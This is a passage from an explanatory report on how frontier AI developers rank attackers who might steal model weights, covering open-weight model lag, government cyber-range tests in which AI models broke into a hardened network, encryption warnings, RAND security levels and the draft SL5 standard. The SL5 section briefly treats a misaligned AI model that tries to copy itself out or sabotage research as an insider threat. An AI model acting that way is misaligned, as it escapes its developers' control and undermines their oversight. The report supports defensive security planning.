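| Great powers | 30 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Rogue states | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Non-state groups | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| Total | 56 | 68.8 | 100.8 |

Leaks raise the total by almost a quarter, and rogue states overtake non-state groups even though neither has become better at hacking. Rogue states stay ahead as long as their leak chance is above 0.375. Both leak chances are invented, and 0.5 may be too high for North Korea, which would not want to share a model that helped it rob exchanges. The total is also slightly too high, because a leaked copy adds little harm if the groups that receive it already have the model.

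The second column assigns each loss to the thief. Assigning it to whoever does the harm would give 30 for great powers, 10 for rogue states and 28.8 for non-state groups, because leaks raise the rate at which non-state groups get a copy from 0.2 to 0.36 times a year. Counting by thief is more useful to a developer deciding whom to keep out, while counting by who does the harm is more useful to a ministry preparing for what happens after a theft. Leaks also strengthen the case for the full security upgrade, which now removes 26.4 more of the expected loss than the basic one, up from 20 without leaks, for the same extra cost of 7.

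In the last column, AI tools raise non-state groups' chance of success from 1% to 3%, which moves them from last place to first. They pass great powers once their chance of success reaches about 2.2%. Developers could not measure such a small change directly, so they have to watch for signs that weaker attackers are improving.

### How far open-weight models trail

One sign is the delay before the abilities of the best closed models appear in models that anyone can download. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Part of AISI's evidence comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2 roughly equalled the best closed models released four months before it at every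 level of difficulty.

Other estimates of the gap are a little longer. The research group Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on several hacking tests and found a gap of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For general ability, Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

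Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these estimates cover only published models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might have much better models they haven't released.

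A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested how well Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Vals, an AI testing company, found a narrower gap when it had models break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder of two scenarios, which involved moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

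For weaker attackers, the low price and lack of safeguards may matter as much as the score. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers also cannot cut off a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, as Kimsuky reportedly already does.

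The gap affects the ranking in two ways. A shorter gap reduces the harm from stealing a model. Based on the figures in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, publishing a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would do about $79 billion of harm with a seven-month gap and $45 billion with a four-month gap. But a shorter gap also lets gangs and terrorists get dangerous abilities sooner, without having to steal them.

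### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the designers had planted no route for an attacker to find, so the models had to do their own research and build some of their own tools. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

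The cost of such an attack fits within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's level for amateurs. But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and some Windows protections were off. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he called it a significant step up. The NCSC told organisations to review their risk assessments.

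The test is therefore good evidence that non-state groups' chance of success is rising, but it can't show whether their chance against a frontier developer is 1% or 3%. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which the worked example requires. If the gap AISI measured holds, an open-weight model should match the two OpenAI models by about the middle of 2027.

### What defenders gain

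Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the companies also argued AI was helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up over years, and called this period the "defenders' window".

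There is some evidence that early access to Mythos Preview helped companies disclose more software flaws. Thirteen large American companies with early access disclosed about 120% more flaws than would be expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology companies without access, according to a post reproduced by Mediafax that summarised a paper on the thirteen. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the thirteen, so they may have been improving faster anyway.

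Disclosing a flaw also helps only if people install the fix. Microsoft had released a fix for EternalBlue two months before WannaCry struck. AI can now shorten the time an attacker needs to turn a published flaw into an attack, while hospitals and factories still have to test each update before they install it. Zhang adds that defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools and have to guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

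A frontier developer should do better than most defenders, since it has the best models before anyone else. Suppose it used them to halve non-state groups' chance of success in the worked example, from 3% to 1.5%. The expected loss from these groups would fall from 48 to 24, ranking them below great powers but still above rogue states.

### The warning about encryption

Attackers who gain new abilities can sometimes use them on data they stole years earlier. In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

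Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that they had each found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. They have not published their methods.

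Many reports confused this with research Anthropic had published days before the warning, which slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the research poses no practical threat, and the two companies say it is unrelated to the warning. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

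According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA also warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". When two computers open a secure connection, they usually agree on a secret key by a method that relies on a hard mathematical problem, then scramble their messages with that key. A spy who records the whole exchange can't read it today, but if somebody later finds a way to solve the problem, the spy can work out the key and read everything. Better encryption protects only messages sent after it is installed.

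The mathematician Michele Mosca put the danger as a simple inequality. Data are at risk if:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the move to new encryption will take, and z is how long until an attacker can break the old encryption. If a developer needs six months to move, weights that will be out of date in seven months are at risk only if the break comes within about thirteen months. Staff vetting records that must stay secret for twenty years are at risk if it comes within twenty and a half years. The warning therefore matters less for weights than for personal records, informants' names and research plans, which could help a spy recruit an employee years later.

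Great powers would gain the most, because recording traffic at scale takes access like Salt Typhoon's. But other adversaries could use the attack methods without an archive of recorded traffic. The NSA's guidance tells operators to remove certain encryption methods, including some used in cryptocurrencies, although it doesn't say that anyone has broken them. A practical way to forge cryptocurrency signatures would be worth more to North Korea's thieves than almost any model.

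This makes the companies' unpublished findings a target in their own right, much as the NSA's tools were in 2016. Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies need to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". Secrecy can only delay the problem, because the weaknesses are mathematical facts that a rival could find independently with its own model.

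### When to revise the model

A threat model should name in advance the events that would make its numbers out of date.

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the model being protected | Less harm from theft, but stronger weak attackers |
| A government test finds a new level of AI hacking ability | Weaker classes' chance of success |
| The developer's own model gains an ability that states would prize | Great powers' number of attempts, and the harm from a theft |
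| Somebody publishes a state's hacking tools | Every other class's chance of success, until defenders install fixes |
| A state's contractor or front loses or sells stolen data | The leak chances |
| A war starts or ends, or a government imposes new sanctions | That state's number of attempts, and whether it prefers theft or sabotage |
| Researchers break a widely used encryption method | Which recorded data to treat as already read |

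A developer will not hear about some of these events when they happen. The American government took seven months to publicly accuse North Korea of the WannaCry attack, and a state that passed a stolen model to a gang would hide it. The developer therefore also needs to revise its ranking on a fixed schedule. A quarterly review makes more sense than a yearly one because open-weight models can catch up in four months. The developer also needs an extra review before it finishes training a model much stronger than its last.

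## Choosing which adversaries to defend against

A developer turns its threat model into a security requirement by deciding which attackers its defences must stop and which it will leave out. Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, the security standard the company now applies to its strongest models, describes the attackers first, then the assets and the routes to them, and finally the chosen measures and the audits that would check them.

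A useful security requirement specifies an attacker, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the company has met it. No test could show that a company had failed to "protect the weights well". But if the model weights must withstand an attack by ten professionals with six months and $1 million, the company can hire such a team to try to steal them. Choosing an attacker is also partly a budget decision, because it determines which defences the company will not pay for.

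### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used requirements of this kind are the security levels that RAND published alongside its scale of attackers. A system at a given level should withstand attackers up to the matching grade on the OC scale. In broad terms, the levels are:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic security |
| SL2 | Lone professionals attacking opportunistically (OC2) | Established good practice throughout the company |
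| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and ways to use the weights without being able to copy them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Stronger defences against spies, eavesdropping, and tampering with buildings and hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | Isolation from outside networks, with controls on staff and suppliers close to those that governments use for secrets |

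SL4 covers kinds of attack that SL3 does not, such as planted job candidates and break-ins to protected hardware. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against them. SL5 mostly covers the same routes as SL4, but the attackers are much better at using them.

Serving customers makes the highest security levels harder to reach. RAND assumed that a commercial model must be available online around the clock, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. SL5 is therefore easier to apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is also the kind of model a great power would most want to steal.

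### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

RAND's levels set goals, but engineers still have to work out how to meet them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March as version 0.1, is a first attempt to do this for the top level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, with advice from about a hundred specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who may not endorse the whole document.

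The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and setting up staff vetting. It adds to NIST's catalogue of security controls, and later versions will cover the many ordinary controls SL5 also needs.

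Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker. They want to protect a developer's most capable models, its research, and the models' inputs and outputs from theft, tampering and disruption. Their main example is a company close to fully automating AI research. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to that threat for a later version.

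The design is a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that handle the weights directly. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Each enclave must fit in one building. The buildings follow American intelligence rules for rooms that hold secrets, with shielding against stray signals, two sets of interlocking doors at each entrance, and no windows unless safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside, and everybody else needs an escort.

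A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if the other defences failed. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 260 days to copy out. The same connection could carry around 20,000 words of text a second, enough for several hundred researchers to read the model's answers. It would be far too slow to coordinate a training run between two sites, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives between them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible.

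Other large questions remain open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without a government's help. Nobody can yet reliably detect when a skilled attacker has poisoned training data. Today's AI chips lack some of the protection the design needs, and their makers generally exclude physical attacks from their own threat models. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so an AI developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

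The target dates may be too late for the case the standard is designed for. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes an internal Anthropic test of how well a model finds the causes of past research problems. The model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. A company also has to decide to switch on SL5 six months in advance, perhaps before it has finished training the model it wants to protect.

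### What developers say they defend against

Anthropic has been unusually open about which attackers its security is not designed to stop. Its August 2026 risk report covers the security of its model weights in an appendix. ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security content. Anthropic describes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope", and adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

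Anthropic's ASL-3 may cover less than RAND's SL3. RAND puts insiders at OC3, so a company at SL3 should be able to withstand an attack by one. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, and if that term includes a skilled engineer acting alone, a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons that ai.rud.is summarises. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are improving. And each legitimate or semi-legitimate route to its models' capabilities that it closes, such as through stricter customer checks or barriers to distillation, makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Developers often treat distillation and weight theft as separate threats, but a company that stops distillation should expect more attempts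 to steal its weights.

Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The public version of the report omits caveats about six of them and does not identify which six. This keeps useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well those six controls work.

Google DeepMind ties security more directly to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection roughly equal to SL2 for a model that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Google DeepMind sets the lowest level for weapons because it doubts that the people who would gain most from such a model are skilled at theft. Considering different attackers for different abilities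 is a sensible use of a threat model, but a group able to steal the model could pass it to one that wants a weapon.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets security standards, called High and Critical, based on what a model can do. In December 2026 the company told reporters that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A customer or a ministry cannot tell from a statement like that which attackers the layers should stop.

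### The December 2026 assessments

The Financial Times report of 4 December that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. In 2025 TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* had already described an outside review that found AI companies and their data centres could not prevent states from stealing weights.

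Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House's National Security Council and has examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between how the companies describe the risks and how much they spend on security. She said that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

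Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, which could have made the rating too harsh or too generous. The objection matters mainly to whether Anthropic has reached SL3 and could stop criminals and insiders. It does little to rebut the charge that Anthropic could not stop a leading state, because Anthropic had said the same in August.

Anthropic has put off other work to improve its defences. A spokesperson said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an earlier effort. From April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. One result is that its computing clusters now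 block all outgoing traffic by default, which would make it harder for an intruder to copy out a large file.

Six weeks is about 12% of a year, close to the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner used to illustrate the effect of strict security. The comparison is loose, because researchers can do other work while a training run waits, and the delay may not recur. The effort was also partly a response to the danger that Anthropic's own AI agents pose inside its systems, so only part of it was meant to keep out spies. Still, it shows that a leading developer can accept a delay of this size and remain competitive.

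### Leaving great powers out

There are three main arguments for excluding great powers. Security against them is expensive. It also slows work by isolating researchers from the internet and from each other, and a company that accepts the delay alone may lose ground to its competitors. Finally, a company lacks information that only governments have. Rosen told the Financial Times that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments. Without them, a company has to guess what a state's best hackers can do.

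An AI developer that excludes states from its threat model sets a limit similar to the one on what American reactor owners must defend against. But the US government has accepted responsibility for defending reactors against stronger attackers. No government has clearly done the same for AI weights, so there may be nobody defending them against states.

The obvious objection to planning only for criminals is that it does not make China any less interested in a model. Anthropic wrote in August that Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers", and China seems very likely to try to steal some frontier model's weights within a year. A developer that plans only for criminals leaves out one of the adversaries most likely to make a serious attempt.

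Anthropic's August report disclosed a model, intended only for internal use, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. ASL-3 is not designed to protect such a model from a rival state. Thezvi thought excluding states was unacceptable because the model's theft would be extremely bad.

It is better for a company to state openly which adversaries it can't defend against than to claim falsely that it is ready for everyone. A ministry can then see where it may need to help, and the company's directors know that they are accepting a risk. A company that excludes states still has some protection against them, because measures against criminals make a spy's work slower and more expensive, even if they can't be relied on to stop it.

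A developer that excludes an adversary from its threat model should still let that affect how it handles its models. A company that cannot keep out Chinese intelligence can keep fewer copies of the weights, run its most sensitive model at a single site, or delay training a model that would be much more valuable to steal. It can also promise to add protection before its models reach a stated ability. Anthropic has made such a promise for models that could automate AI research, and by the time it has them it plans to have completed research projects aimed at "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". Thezvi considers the plan useful but insufficient, since theft is only one of the dangers of such a model. The protection may also come too late, because the research will not protect a model until engineers have built what it recommends.

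The weight the three arguments deserve depends on the model. If open-weight models will match it in a few months, the harm from theft by a state may not justify SL4. If it could do most of a company's AI research, the delay would do little harm compared with theft, and a lack of threat intelligence is a reason to ask the government for help rather than to leave the model at SL3.

### Who should pay and who should check

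In the invented example of the two upgrades, the company turned down the full one because it cost 7 more and gave the company only 4 of the 20 in extra protection. If a government paid slightly more than 3 of the extra cost, the company would do better to choose the full upgrade, and everyone else would gain 16 in protection. A legal requirement would produce the same upgrade at the company's expense.

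A subsidy may pay for security that a company would have bought anyway, while a requirement is harder on small developers. Equal rules for every company would remove one obstacle to both methods, because no company would fall behind by obeying them, but companies in other countries might not face the same rules.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, reviews how American security rules work in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and several other fields. It found that companies often failed to comply when nobody independent checked. In the early years of American health privacy law, the government relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some did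 not use multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now have to pass an outside assessment.

Checking compliance takes staff and lasting legal authority. The American health regulator covers more than a million organisations and at one point had 60 investigators. For chemical plants, the government set 18 security goals and let each site decide how to meet them, subject to review of its plan. But the law behind the programme expired in 2023, so the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can no longer enforce it. Frontier AI would be easier to inspect than health care because it has perhaps a dozen companies. That makes it more like nuclear power, where the regulator uses reported problems to decide which licensees to inspect more closely.

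Mitch and colleagues compare four arrangements for AI:

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

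These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They had too little public data to tell which existing regime produces the best security, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Even so, the first arrangement has a clear advantage for defending against great powers, because it is the only one of the four whose proposed requirements explicitly include protection against states.

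The last arrangement could start sooner because it would not have to wait for a new law. Governments could share intelligence with developers, test their defences using the methods a foreign state would use, and open official vetting programmes to their staff. This would give companies information they lack. It would not make them spend more than they wanted to, so it works better as a first step than as a substitute for rules.

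Inspectors with access to a company's systems could also settle disputes like the one over the December assessments. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called on AI companies to give independent evaluators access to their internal systems. Inspectors would need to protect what they learned, because a list of a developer's weaknesses would be almost as useful to a thief as a stolen password.

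### A checklist for a finished threat model

A reader who has to approve a developer's threat model, such as a company director or a government official, can check five things:

1. **Named adversaries.** The document should name countries or kinds of group and describe their people, time and money. "Well-resourced actors" is too vague to test a defence against.
2. **Stated exclusions.** It should say which attackers the defences are not meant to stop, why, and whether anybody else has agreed to deal with them.
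3. **Evidence for each rank.** It should separate evidence that an adversary is able to attack from evidence that it wants to or has already tried. It should also say what finding would change the order.
4. **Links between adversaries.** It should record who might sell, leak or hand a stolen model to whom. An adversary near the bottom of the list may matter because of who would get its copy.
5. **A date for revision.** It should give the date of the next review and the events that would bring it forward, such as the release of an open-weight model as good as the one under protection.
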